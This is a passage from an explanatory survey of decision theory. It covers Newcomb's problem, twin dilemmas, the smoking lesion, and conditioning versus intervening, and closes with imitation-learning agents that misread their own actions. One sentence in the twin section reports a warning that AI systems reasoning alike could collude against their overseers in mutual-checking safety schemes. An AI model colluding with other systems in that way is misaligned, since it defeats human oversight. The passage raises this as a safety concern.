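Utility indifference conditions on a stop request, while causal indifference intervenes on it. A modeller must also choose between conditioning and intervening when calculating the value of the agent's own decision. In the file-clearing example, both methods give the same expected score, because once the assistant has seen the result of its self-check, its warning is related to the rest of the job only through its effects. The scores can differ when something else in the world predicts the agent or reasons as it does. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, expect this to happen more often with AI systems than with people, because others can copy or inspect an AI system's code.

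### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing \$1,000 and an opaque box containing either \$1,000,000 or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put the \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

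The decision $D$ and the prediction $P$ both affect the utility $U$, but the modeller also has to explain why $D$ and $P$ match so often. An arrow from $D$ to $P$ would fit the data but would not be causal, because the predictor has finished before the agent chooses. An arrow from $P$ to $D$ would be wrong too, since the agent can't see the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues add mechanism variables instead. The agent's decision rule $\tilde{D}$ determines its decision and also influences $\tilde{P}$, the way the predictor arrives at its forecast:

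$$D \leftarrow \tilde{D} \rightarrow \tilde{P} \rightarrow P \rightarrow U.$$

A separate arrow runs from $D$ to $U$. The decision rule causes both the decision and the prediction, so the decision is evidence about the prediction without causing it.

Three decision theories use this graph differently. In the table, $o$ is whatever the agent has observed and $p$ is the probability that the opaque box is full.

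| Theory | Expected utility of an option | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential (EDT) | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D=d,\ o]$ | \$990,000 | \$11,000 |
| Causal (CDT) | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(D=d),\ o]$ | $p \times$ \$1,000,000 | $p \times$ \$1,000,000 + \$1,000 |
| Functional (FDT) | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde{D}=\tilde{d})]$ | \$990,000 | \$11,000 |

An EDT agent conditions on its decision. If it takes only the opaque box, that box is full with probability 0.99. If it takes both, the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, so the expected value of taking both is $0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$. The agent therefore takes one box. It would do the same with a much worse predictor. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that one box has the higher conditional value whenever the predictor's accuracy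 exceeds 50.05%.

A CDT agent intervenes on its decision, which deletes the arrow from $\tilde{D}$ to $D$. The decision then carries no information about the prediction, so $p$ is the same in both columns. Taking both boxes is \$1,000 better whatever the opaque box holds, so the agent doesn't need to know $p$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) objects that such an intervention is artificial for an agent that is part of the world it models.

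Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure rather than a single physical act. MacDermott and colleagues represent this as an intervention on $\tilde{D}$. The decision and the prediction are both descendants of $\tilde{D}$, so the intervention changes them together and restores the comparison between \$990,000 and \$11,000.

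The three calculations also need different data. For EDT, observing what similar agents choose and receive is enough. For CDT, an experimenter has to assign acts at random in a way the predictor cannot foresee. To learn the effect of a rule, the experimenter has to assign rules at random and let the predictor respond to them.

### Seeing the money before choosing

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, so an information link runs from $P$ to $D$. The predictor filled the second box if it expected that the agent would take only that box after seeing it full.

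Suppose the agent sees the million. An EDT agent conditions on this observation, which blocks the path from its decision back through $\tilde{D}$ to the prediction. It compares \$1,000,000 with \$1,001,000 and takes both boxes. A CDT agent makes the same comparison and the same choice. (One sentence in MacDermott and colleagues' paper has CDT taking one box here, but their formula and their table of results both give two.)

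FDT's formula contains no observation. It compares whole rules, and the rule affects whether the agent sees a full box in the first place. Suppose the agent always takes the \$1,000 if the second box is empty. The two rules are then worth:

- leave the \$1,000 if the second box is full: $0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010$
- always take both boxes: $0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$

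MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateless if it selects a rule without conditioning on observations. Updateless versions of EDT and CDT also leave the \$1,000, so this result doesn't require FDT's unusual view of dependence. Selecting a rule is not enough, because an agent that conditions on the full box before comparing rules still finds that taking both boxes is \$1,000 better.

Yudkowsky and Soares use precommitment to argue for the updateless choice. If EDT and CDT agents knew the problem was coming, they would bind themselves to leave the \$1,000, and an agent that predictably acts as though it had done so gets the same benefit without having to bind itself. They compare the problem to one in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if she expects the traveller to pay her \$1,000 on reaching the city. Many people think the traveller should pay, even though the rescue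 is over by then. The argument against the updateless choice is that the agent in front of a full box gives up money it can see and gets nothing in return. Neal reports that advocates of both EDT and CDT widely regard taking both boxes as rational here.

If the predictor forecast what the agent would do, the prediction and the decision would depend on each other, and the graph would contain a loop. An agent that took one box when the second was empty and both when it was full would then falsify every forecast. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the loop by making predictions depend on the decision rule, not on the decision itself.

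### Agents with the same code

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays against another agent running identical code. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each gets \$1,000,000 if both cooperate and \$1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets \$1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

An EDT agent cooperates, because its own cooperation is evidence that its twin will cooperate. It compares the \$1,000,000 it expects if it cooperates with the \$1,000 it expects if it defects. A CDT agent defects, because defecting adds \$1,000 whatever the twin does. If the twins' choices matched only 99% of the time, the EDT agent would expect \$990,000 from cooperating and \$11,000 from defecting, as in Newcomb's problem.

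The value of intervening on a decision rule also depends on what setting the rule means. Under a physical interpretation, the intervention changes only how this copy of the code compiles. The shared source code is then a common cause of both agents' rules, and the intervention cuts the agent's rule off from it. The twin's rule stays the same, so defecting is better. Under a logical interpretation, the intervention changes what the code compiles to wherever it runs. The graph then has an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's, and cooperating is better.

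FDT uses the logical reading, although nobody has yet explained how to discover logical effects by experiment. The physical and logical graphs are the same in both versions of Newcomb's problem and differ only in the case of the twins.

| Theory | Calculation | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid D,\ o]$ | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(D),\ o]$ | both | both | defect |
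| Updateless EDT | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \tilde{D}]$ | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde{D})]$, physical graph | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde{D})]$, logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It makes the same choices as FDT in all three problems and needs no theory of logical effects.

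Some safety proposals use several AI systems to check one another, and assume that each system does best by exposing the others. MacDermott and colleagues warn that systems that reason like the cooperating twins could instead collude against their overseers.

### A lesion instead of a predictor

In the original Newcomb's problem and the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that condition on their decision end up richer than agents that intervene on it. The smoking lesion problem is the usual example of conditioning leading to the wrong choice. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and lung cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth \$1,000 to an agent, and avoiding cancer is worth \$1,000,000.

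Suppose half the population has the lesion, 74% of people with it smoke, and 26% of people without it do. About 74% of smokers then get cancer, compared with 26% of non-smokers. An agent that conditions on its choice values smoking at about \$266,000 and refraining at about \$735,000, so it refrains, even though refraining does not prevent cancer. A CDT agent smokes, since this adds \$1,000 whether or not it has the lesion. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion, unlike a predictor's forecast, does not depend on what the agent's decision procedure would output.

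Evidentialists reply that the agent has left out something it knows. On the account that the philosopher Ellery Eells developed, and that Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out in formulas, the lesion can affect a decision only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Suppose it works by producing a craving, which 90% of people with the lesion have and 10% of people without it. If 80% of those with the craving smoke and 20% of the others do, we get the smoking rates above. But among people with the craving, 90% have the lesion whether they smoke or not:

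$$P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{smoke, craving}) = P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{craving}) = 0.9.$$

In terms of d-separation, observing the craving blocks the path from smoking back to the lesion. An agent that notices its craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds none. It values smoking at \$109,000 and refraining at \$108,000, so it smokes. This reply is called the tickle defence because any inner sign, such as a tickle, could replace the craving.

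Khan notes that the reasoning behind this defence also leads an EDT agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, if the agent already knows from its beliefs and desires everything that its choice would reveal about the prediction. This is a drawback for anyone who favours EDT for its winnings.

It also fails if the lesion affects how people decide rather than what they want. Neal imagines a world in which everyone enjoys smoking equally and knows the same facts, but the lesion inclines people towards a decision rule that favours smoking. There is no craving to notice, so the choice is the first sign of the lesion, and EDT seems to recommend refraining. On a mechanised graph, the lesion has an arrow into $\tilde{D}$. Intervening on the rule deletes this arrow, but in Newcomb's problem it keeps the arrow from $\tilde{D}$ to the predictor, so an agent can consistently take one box and smoke.

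Eells thought such a lesion impossible among rational people because they would all use the correct rule. Neal answers that this requires everyone to have settled which rule is correct, and philosophers still disagree after decades of thinking about it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept the tickle defence and recommend replacing the smoking lesion with a blackmail problem as a test case. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would do \$1,000,000 of damage. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter asking for \$1,000, but only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because it reasons that paying would mean no termites and a loss of \$1,000, while refusing would mean termites and a loss of \$1,000,000.

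Knowing its own desires doesn't help this agent. The letter depends on both the termites and how the agent would respond, so it is a collider, and receiving it makes the two informative about each other. If the chance of termites is 1%, an agent that always refuses loses \$10,000 on average and one that always pays loses \$10,990. An updateless EDT agent compares these two averages and refuses, so the error comes from conditioning on the letter and the act together.

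Khan finds another limit in a problem called Death in Damascus. Death predicts which city a traveller will be in tomorrow and will wait for her there. She can stay in Damascus or pay a small price to flee to Aleppo. An EDT agent stays, because Death will probably find it either way and fleeing has a price. A CDT agent has no stable answer, because as soon as it leans towards one city, the other looks safer. Khan analyses a version of the tickle defence in which the agent learns its own inclinations as it deliberates. In Newcomb's problem this always leads the EDT agent to the causal answer, but in Damascus the result depends on exactly how the agent's self-knowledge develops.

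### How the predictor works

A modeller can't infer which arrows to draw from an accuracy of 99%. Neal argues that any predictor we could build today would sort people into categories, for example by education or religion, and look up how members of each category usually choose. Such a predictor might be right 80% of the time. The expected payoff under EDT is then \$800,000 for taking one box and \$201,000 for taking both, so EDT recommends one box.

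In the changed graph, a person's background influences both their decision rule and the prediction, but no arrow runs from the rule to the prediction. Intervening on the rule no longer affects whether the box is filled, so updateless CDT takes both boxes, as ordinary CDT does. Neal is unsure what FDT recommends here. If it recommends both boxes, its followers end up no richer than CDT agents.

The problem with conditioning is easier to see in a simpler case, where the predictor makes one forecast for everybody based on what most people do. If most people take one box, every opaque box is full; otherwise, every one is empty. An agent that sees itself as typical will treat its choice as evidence about the majority, so EDT again favours one box. Yet in either case, people who take both boxes leave with \$1,000 more than people who take one.

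At the other extreme, the predictor might run a detailed simulation of the agent. Neal argues that the agent then can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and should give each a probability of one half. If it is the original, taking one box loses \$1,000. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in \$1,000,000 for the original. The average gain is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1{,}000) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000{,}000) = 499{,}500,$$

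so CDT itself recommends one box. This assumes that the simulation is conscious and cares what the original receives. Neal points out that a program on an ordinary computer would be easy to simulate perfectly, but leaves open whether the argument carries over to AI systems.

### Scoring a theory by imposing it on a population

People who argue about these cases often say that one theory does better than another without saying what they are measuring. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, tries to fix this with a structural causal model in which each agent is one setting of the exogenous variables. The model has a variable for the decision theory $T$ the agent follows and another for the agent's beliefs about the model. Having both variables separates what an agent expects from what actually happens, which the usual formulas for EDT and CDT do not do.

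The score of a theory $t$ is $\mathbb{E}[U_{T=t}]$, the average utility if a policy-maker made everyone follow $t$, perhaps through education. In the smoking example, imposing CDT makes everyone smoke, and half of them get cancer because half have the lesion, so the average is \$501,000. Imposing EDT without the tickle defence makes everyone refrain, which gives an average of \$500,000.

Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory. In Sjölander's definitions, a CDT agent picks the act with the best average effect across the population, $\mathbb{E}[U_{D=d}]$, while a personal decision theorist picks the act that is best for that particular agent, $\mathbb{E}[U_{D=d} \mid \varepsilon]$, where $\varepsilon$ stands for the agent's own exogenous variables. Suppose 70% of people are better off smoking and 30% are better off not smoking, and each gets 1 point for the act that suits them and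 0 for the other. CDT agents would all smoke and average 0.7 points, while personal decision theorists would average 1.

Sjölander proves that personal decision theory scores at least as well as every other theory under two assumptions:

1. Agents have correct beliefs about the quantities that their theory uses. For a CDT agent, these are population averages. For a personal decision theorist, they are the exact results that each act would have for that agent.
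2. The theory affects utility only through the act it leads to.

In the proof, the second assumption implies that only acts matter, and the first implies that every agent knows its own best act and performs it. Under the same assumptions, CDT scores at least as well as any theory, including EDT, that has every agent do the same thing.

Much of the argument depends on the first assumption, because it gives personal decision theorists far more knowledge than it gives their rivals. MacDermott and colleagues' formula for CDT conditions on what the agent has observed. A CDT agent that observed everything about itself would make the same choices as a personal decision theorist, and Sjölander suspects that some authors have always understood CDT this way.

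Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption if the predictor can detect which theory an agent follows, because the theory then affects the contents of the box directly. Both CDT and personal decision theory recommend taking both boxes, and EDT recommends one. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects an agent to take both. CDT scores higher only if

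$$\Delta < \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.001.$$

If the predictor stays 99% accurate after the change, $\Delta$ is 0.98, and EDT averages \$990,000 while CDT averages \$11,000. If the predictor relies only on things like age and education, which the policy-maker hasn't altered, $\Delta$ is 0. If it then fills half the boxes, CDT averages \$501,000 and EDT \$500,000. Both predictors could have had the same track record before the change.

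The score therefore turns part of the dispute into a factual question about $\Delta$, but it doesn't settle which score to use. Imposing a theory is an intervention on the agents' decision rules, so it closely resembles the comparison in updateless CDT. Someone who holds the predictions fixed and varies only the act will always find that taking both boxes is \$1,000 better. A defender of CDT can accept that EDT agents end up richer and reply, as the philosopher James Joyce does, that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares make a matching point against CDT's appeal to dominance, the claim that taking both boxes is better in every case. They argue that each theory has its own account of what would happen under the alternatives, and so its own version of dominance.

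Developers who train many copies of an agent are in much the same position as Sjölander's policy-maker, because they set the decision rule and other systems may respond to it. To use the score, they would have to change the rule and measure how the predictions change, since $\Delta$ cannot be inferred from a predictor's past accuracy.

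## Whether an agent should treat its choices as interventions

The CDT formula in the last section contains $\mathrm{do}(D=d)$, which cuts the agent's decision off from its causes. But a person's choice depends on their beliefs, desires and character, and an AI system's output depends on its goals, its design and what it has been told. Anyone who writes do(act) in a decision problem assumes that the act carries no information about these causes or about anything else they affect. The assumption is safe when an engineer disables an assistant's warnings, because the engineer isn't responding to whether a particular plan is faulty. It is less safe when the agent decides, and in Newcomb's problem, whether the agent takes one box or two depends on whether it makes this assumption.

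### One formula and two views of choice

Glymour and Meek (1994), in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the debate between evidential and causal decision theorists is misplaced. Both can maximise expected utility with the evidential formula, but they differ over whether to condition on the act itself or on a separate event that brings the act about.

Suppose an agent's background $B$ influences both its act $A$ and the prediction $P$. The modeller adds a variable $I$, with one value for each act it can force and another for leaving the act to its usual causes:

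$$I \rightarrow A \leftarrow B \rightarrow P.$$

Nothing else in the graph causes $I$, and $A$ is a collider that blocks the path from $I$ to $P$. If the predictor is right 95% of the time, learning that the agent takes one box makes it 95% likely that the opaque box is full, but learning that $I$ forced the agent to take one box leaves that probability at its prior value. An agent that conditions on $I$ therefore takes both boxes, even though it calculates expected utility with the evidentialist's formula.

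The obvious objection is that a player in Newcomb's problem has no reason to think she is intervening, since she knows that the predictor foresees choices like hers. The best reply, from Stern's *The Chances of Choices*, is that a choice is genuine only if nothing else in the model causes it, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. So even if the player is almost certain that she isn't making a genuine choice, she should plan only for the case in which she is. On this account, causal and evidential decision theorists agree that people should do whatever makes good outcomes likely, but disagree about what it takes to choose. Stern (2019) notes in *Decision and Intervention* that Glymour and Meek take no stand on whether agents should see themselves as intervening.

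Pearl argues from common sense that agents should treat every genuine decision as an intervention. An example in Stern's *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs* (2016) shows why this is appealing. Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, so yellowish skin is normally a sign of fatigue. But Moriah's plan to dye her skin doesn't depend on her iron levels, so it would be silly for her to worry that the dye will make fatigue more likely. In Pearl's words, interventions "change the probabilities that acts normally obey".

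Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, also interprets causal decision theory in terms of interventions, and extends the approach to problems with crystal balls and time travellers. He adds a methodological reason for using causal models, which is that they require theorists to state what they think causes what and which question about the choice they are asking. This is a good reason to use causal models, but it doesn't show that the choice is an intervention.

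### Interventions the agent does not control

*Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (Schwarz) objects that the required intervention may not exist. Suppose the agent's background fully determines its choice, and the predictor makes mistakes only because it sees that background imperfectly. Nothing outside the model influences the act, so there is no intervention $I$ to condition on, yet the agent still has to decide. Schwarz points out that many people study decision theory in order to program artificial agents, and almost nobody thinks robots have freedom from prior causes.

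Even when something outside the model influences the act, that influence may not be the agent's choice. Suppose an agent's general disposition usually settles how many boxes it takes, but random electromagnetic fluctuations in its muscles sometimes make it take one. These fluctuations fit the technical definition of an intervention because they set the act independently of the disposition, so in this model do(take one box) means that a fluctuation makes the agent take one box. The agent doesn't control the fluctuations, and they don't respond to its beliefs or desires, so they are no guide to what it should choose. A hardware fault that changed an AI system's output would qualify as an intervention in the same way.

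An interventionist could reply that $I$ should represent the agent's own decision, not noise. But the modeller would then have to show that the decision is independent of the agent's background, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### When a choice is evidence about the probabilities

Schwarz takes another objection from Stern's work. Even if an agent is sure of the causal graph and that it is intervening, it may not know the probabilities. In a version of the smoking lesion problem, the agent thinks two hypotheses equally likely. On one, it has a 0.9 chance of intervening to smoke and a 0.9 chance of cancer. On the other, both chances are 0.1. Smoking and cancer are independent on each hypothesis.

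If the agent intervenes to smoke, this is evidence for the first hypothesis, whose probability rises to 0.9. The probability of cancer given that intervention is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82,$$

compared with 0.18 if it intervenes to abstain. An agent that conditions on its interventions therefore has a strong reason to abstain, although it is certain that smoking is harmless. This is the mistake that interventions were supposed to prevent.

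Stern's interventionist decision theory avoids it by evaluating each act separately under every causal hypothesis $K$, which consists of a graph and the probabilities that go with it. It then averages the results using the agent's present confidence in each hypothesis:

$$U(a) = \sum_K P(K)\,V(\mathrm{do}(A=a), K).$$

Suppose smoking is worth 1 and cancer −10. Smoking is then worth −8 on the first hypothesis and 0 on the second, for an average of −4. Abstaining is worth −9 and −1, for an average of −5, so the agent smokes. If it had conditioned on its intervention, it would have valued smoking at −7.2 and abstaining at −1.8. Stern adapts this averaging method from the philosopher David Lewis, who averaged over complete accounts of how everything the agent cares about depends on its acts. No real agent could consider accounts that detailed, but a causal graph can cover just the few variables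 that matter.

Schwarz accepted the averaging but suggested dropping the interventions. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can consider one hypothesis in which the opaque box is certainly full and another in which it is certainly empty. Taking both boxes is \$1,000 better under each hypothesis, even if the agent conditions on its ordinary act. It would then no longer matter that interventions might be missing or outside the agent's control.

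In a later post, *IDT again*, Schwarz reports that Stern has shown the repair to be harder than this. If the box is certainly full, its contents don't depend on the prediction, so the arrow from the prediction to the box is unnecessary. Including it breaks the Minimality Condition, a standard rule that a causal graph should have no arrow that could be removed while preserving the usual link between causes and probabilities. The modeller could let the contents depend on the prediction, but then taking one box would be evidence that the box is full. Preventing this would require unusual conditional probabilities with the direction of causation already built in.

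An orthodox causal model therefore seems to need a single hypothesis for the whole of Newcomb's problem, at least when the predictor's accuracy is known. With only one hypothesis, averaging changes nothing, and the answer again depends on whether the choice is an intervention. Schwarz doubts that it is, because the player should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever she decides. He ends the post with more doubt about using causal models in decision theory. Lewis's own theory avoids the difficulty because it doesn't require each hypothesis to be an orthodox causal graph, and it still recommends taking both boxes.

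In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to defend Glymour and Meek's simpler formula. In the smoking example, the agent's choice was evidence only because the agent's chance of smoking differed between the two hypotheses. If that chance had been 0.5 under both, choosing to smoke would not have been evidence for either, and the probability of cancer would have stayed at 0.5. Stern proves that this holds generally when each option has the same chance under every hypothesis. That condition would be met if genuine choice required either that agents be certain, as they decide, how likely they are to choose each option, or that all their options be equally likely.

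Real choices probably meet neither condition. A lifelong smoker doesn't seem equally likely to smoke and to abstain, and may not know the exact chance of each. Stern doesn't claim that the conditions hold, and suggests that if they don't, this could become an argument against causal decision theory.

### Being 70% sure that one is intervening

Stern's dissertation argues that some agents should be certain that they are not intervening. Suppose a predictor is right 95% of the time and fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The player doesn't control the weather, so her choice can't make the predictor fail, and she should condition on her act. Other players should be unsure whether they are intervening. If 10 of 100 players have free will and make choices that the predictor cannot foresee, but no player knows whether she is one of them, each should be 10% confident that she is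 intervening.

The simplest way to handle partial confidence is to average the two formulas. If $c$ is the agent's confidence that it is intervening, then

$$U(a) = c\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(A=a)] + (1-c)\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid A=a].$$

The table applies this to a player who is 70% confident, with a predictor that is 95% accurate when she isn't intervening. As before, $p$ is the probability that the opaque box is full if her choice carries no information about it.

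| Choice | If intervening | If not intervening | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | \$1,000,000$p$ | \$950,000 | \$700,000$p$ + \$285,000 |
| Both boxes | \$1,000,000$p$ + \$1,000 | \$51,000 | \$700,000$p$ + \$16,000 |

If the player is 70% confident that she is intervening, taking one box is better by \$269,000, whatever $p$ is. She should take both only if she is more than 899/900 (about 99.9%) sure that she is intervening. The threshold is this high because the million is so much larger than the thousand. If a full opaque box held only \$2,000, the threshold would be about 44%, and a player who was 70% confident would do better by \$460 to take both. Stern gives no general method for working out how confident an agent should be. An agent's exact confidence hardly matters with the original prizes, but it could determine which choice is better with the smaller one.

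Stern goes on to reject this average because an agent can fail to intervene in more than one way. Suppose some children have a weird obsession with Halloween, which makes them more likely both to have yellowish skin and to be ostracised at school. Moriah is certain that her iron levels don't affect her plan to dye her skin, but she is only 70% sure that she doesn't have such an obsession influencing it. Say the costume is worth 1 point to her, fatigue would lose her 5 and being ostracised 10. Children with yellowish skin are 40 percentage points more likely than others to suffer from fatigue and 20 points more likely to be ostracised. The simple average values dyeing her skin, compared with leaving it alone, at

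$$1 - 0.3 \times (0.4 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 10) = -0.2.$$

This counts the link with fatigue against the plan, even though Moriah knows it is irrelevant. Stern's generalised theory avoids this by evaluating her intention to dye her skin and letting the causal hypotheses disagree about where that intention comes from:

$$U(a) = \sum_K P(K)\,V(I=i_a, K),$$

where $i_a$ is the intention to do $a$. In one hypothesis nothing else in the model causes the intention, and in the other the obsession does. Iron deficiency causes it in neither. If an intention caused by the obsession is as strong a sign of being ostracised as yellowish skin is, the plan is worth $1 - 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 0.4$, so Moriah should go ahead. In the Newcomb example there is only one way to fail to intervene, so the two methods agree.

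In the smoking lesion problem, the generalised theory implies that an agent has some reason not to smoke if it suspects that the lesion influences its intentions, even though smoking is harmless. Most philosophers reject this conclusion. Stern accepts it and suggests that people find it odd because they tend to assume that they are intervening.

Pearl's supporters could reply that an agent that cannot intervene has no decision to make. Stern answers with the philosopher Michael Dummett's argument that a player who believes the predictor already knows her choice still has to make up her mind, and will do whatever she decides. This seems right, and it also applies to a computer program whose output is fully determined, since the program still has to work out what to do.

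### Modelling the decision inside the graph

Most causal decision theorists take both boxes, but Stern notes that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn is an exception. Spohn argued in 2012 that a causal theorist who includes the causes of the coming decision in the model should take only one box.

An ordinary causal model of a decision leaves out the causes of the act. Spohn's reflexive decision theory adds the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that will lead to the act. In Newcomb's problem, the decision situation causes both the act and the prediction. The agent can therefore compare decision situations by their effects, much as it could compare decision rules by intervening on them. It prefers the decision situation that leads to taking one box, without treating its act as evidence.

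The difficulty is that the decision situation can affect the prediction only if it exists before the prediction is made, so a player who starts thinking when she is already in front of the boxes is too late. Stern makes a similar point about a perfect predictor, saying that to influence the outcome, the player must in effect set herself to take one box before the prediction. Spohn's model shows which state it is best to be in, but a critic can still say that an agent should take both boxes once the prediction has been made.

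### Choices made with evidence about their outcome

Hitchcock's approach works well in a simple case where an agent already knows something about what will happen after it chooses. Suppose smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and a reliable oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken whatever you do. If you condition on this and treat your choice as an intervention, smoking no longer affects your chance of cancer, so you may as well smoke if you enjoy it.

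In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern finds cases where the same method fails. A burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random tonight and break down its door if necessary. An infallible crystal ball shows that your door will be down tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, but you would hurt your foot and lose 1 point, while a burglary would lose you 1,000. If you don't kick the door and nobody else would break it, the burglar must be coming, so you expect to lose 1,000. If you do kick it, your kick explains the broken door, so the chance of a burglary is back to 1 in 1,000 and you expect to lose only 2.

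Conditioning on the evidence therefore favours kicking, but kicking doesn't affect which house the burglar picks. The door is a collider between the kick and the burglary, so knowing that it will be down makes the two dependent. Treating the kick as an intervention doesn't remove this dependence, because an intervention cuts only the arrows into the kick, and the door is an effect of the kick.

Stern solves this by treating the evidence as an intervention too. You reason as though something unrelated to you or the burglar will bring the door down. The chance of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 either way, so you expect to lose 2 if you kick the door and 1 if you don't. Stern justifies this by requiring a genuine choice to be independent of both its causes and whatever the agent already knows.

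This gives the causal theorist's answer, but only if you set aside your well-supported belief that there is a burglar if the door is not kicked. Stern acknowledges that causal theorists may have to give up the standard rule for updating on evidence during deliberation, and takes no position on whether refusing to kick is right.

### Writing an intervention as conditioning

Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, proves that the probabilities after an intervention can be written as averages of ordinary conditional probabilities. If $pa$ stands for the values of the parents of $X$, then for any outcome $v$,

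$$P(v \mid \mathrm{do}(X=x)) = \sum_{pa} P(v \mid x, pa)\,P(pa).$$

For example, suppose the file-clearing assistant withholds one in ten of its warnings at random. The warning's only parent is the self-check, which flags 10% of jobs. Without a warning, the user stops 60 in 900 of the unflagged jobs and 60% of the flagged ones. Huber's formula gives $0.9 \times 60/900 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, the figure found earlier for disabled warnings. Conditioning on the lack of a warning gives about 0.07, because it leaves out most of the flagged jobs, while Huber's formula keeps their weight at 10%.

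Huber also gives a version that averages over the exogenous variables instead of the parents. It requires the modeller to know which variables are exogenous, but not to draw the rest of the graph.

Both versions need conditional probabilities that may be undefined. If the assistant always passed on a flag, there would never be a flagged job without a warning, so the probability of a stop in such a job would be undefined. The exogenous version always has this problem, because the exogenous variables determine what the agent does and give every other act probability zero. Huber acknowledges that such gaps can arise and assumes the usual precautions will deal with them. One remedy is to calculate the missing values from the functions in a causal model, but the modeller then needs the full model after all.

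Huber concludes that at least one version of causal decision theory is a form of evidential decision theory that uses all of the agent's evidence. The agent conditions both on the act and on having brought it about itself. In Newcomb's problem, however, the formula gives the player's possible backgrounds the same weights whichever act she considers. An evidentialist can accept the mathematics but reply that the weights should change with the act, because her choice is evidence about her background.

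## Learning agents that predict their own actions

The choice between conditioning and intervening also matters in practice for sequence models, such as large language models, which predict the next item in a sequence from the items so far. Developers can turn a sequence model into an agent by training it on records of what experts did and saw, then carrying out the actions it predicts. Those actions become part of the sequence the agent uses to make later predictions. The agent can treat its own actions as evidence about the world, as it did with the experts' actions, or as interventions.

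### How an imitator deludes itself

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show what goes wrong when a model treats its own actions as evidence. In their example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records omit what the expert knew. In the causal graph, the location of the prize, $\Theta$, has arrows to both the box opened, $A$, and its contents, $O$, and $A$ has an arrow to $O$.

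The model predicts the expert perfectly well. Whenever the expert opens box 1, the prize is there. But when the model has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. Suppose it picks box 1. If it conditions on this, it becomes certain that box 1 holds the prize, because an expert would have opened box 1 only in that case. It would have been just as certain about box 2. Treating the pick as an intervention gives the right answer:

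$$P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(A=1)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, A=1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

In general, after an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the two ways of updating are

$$\text{conditioning: } P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$
$$\text{intervening: } P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

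The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the probability that an expert would do $a$ if $\theta$ were true. An agent that chose $a$ without knowing $\theta$ should drop this factor, so that it learns about $\theta$ from the results of its actions but not from the actions themselves. At each step, it draws its next action from $P(A_{t+1} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{1:t}), o_{1:t})$.

The extra factor can outweigh evidence that the agent is wrong. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being best, then pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its pull as an intervention, the probability that arm 3 is best falls to 8%. If it conditions on its pull, the probability rises to 33%,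 and a second failure on the same arm raises it to 50%. In three simulated runs of 20 rounds with each method, two of the conditioning agents settled on a wrong arm, while all three intervening agents ended up mostly pulling the best one.

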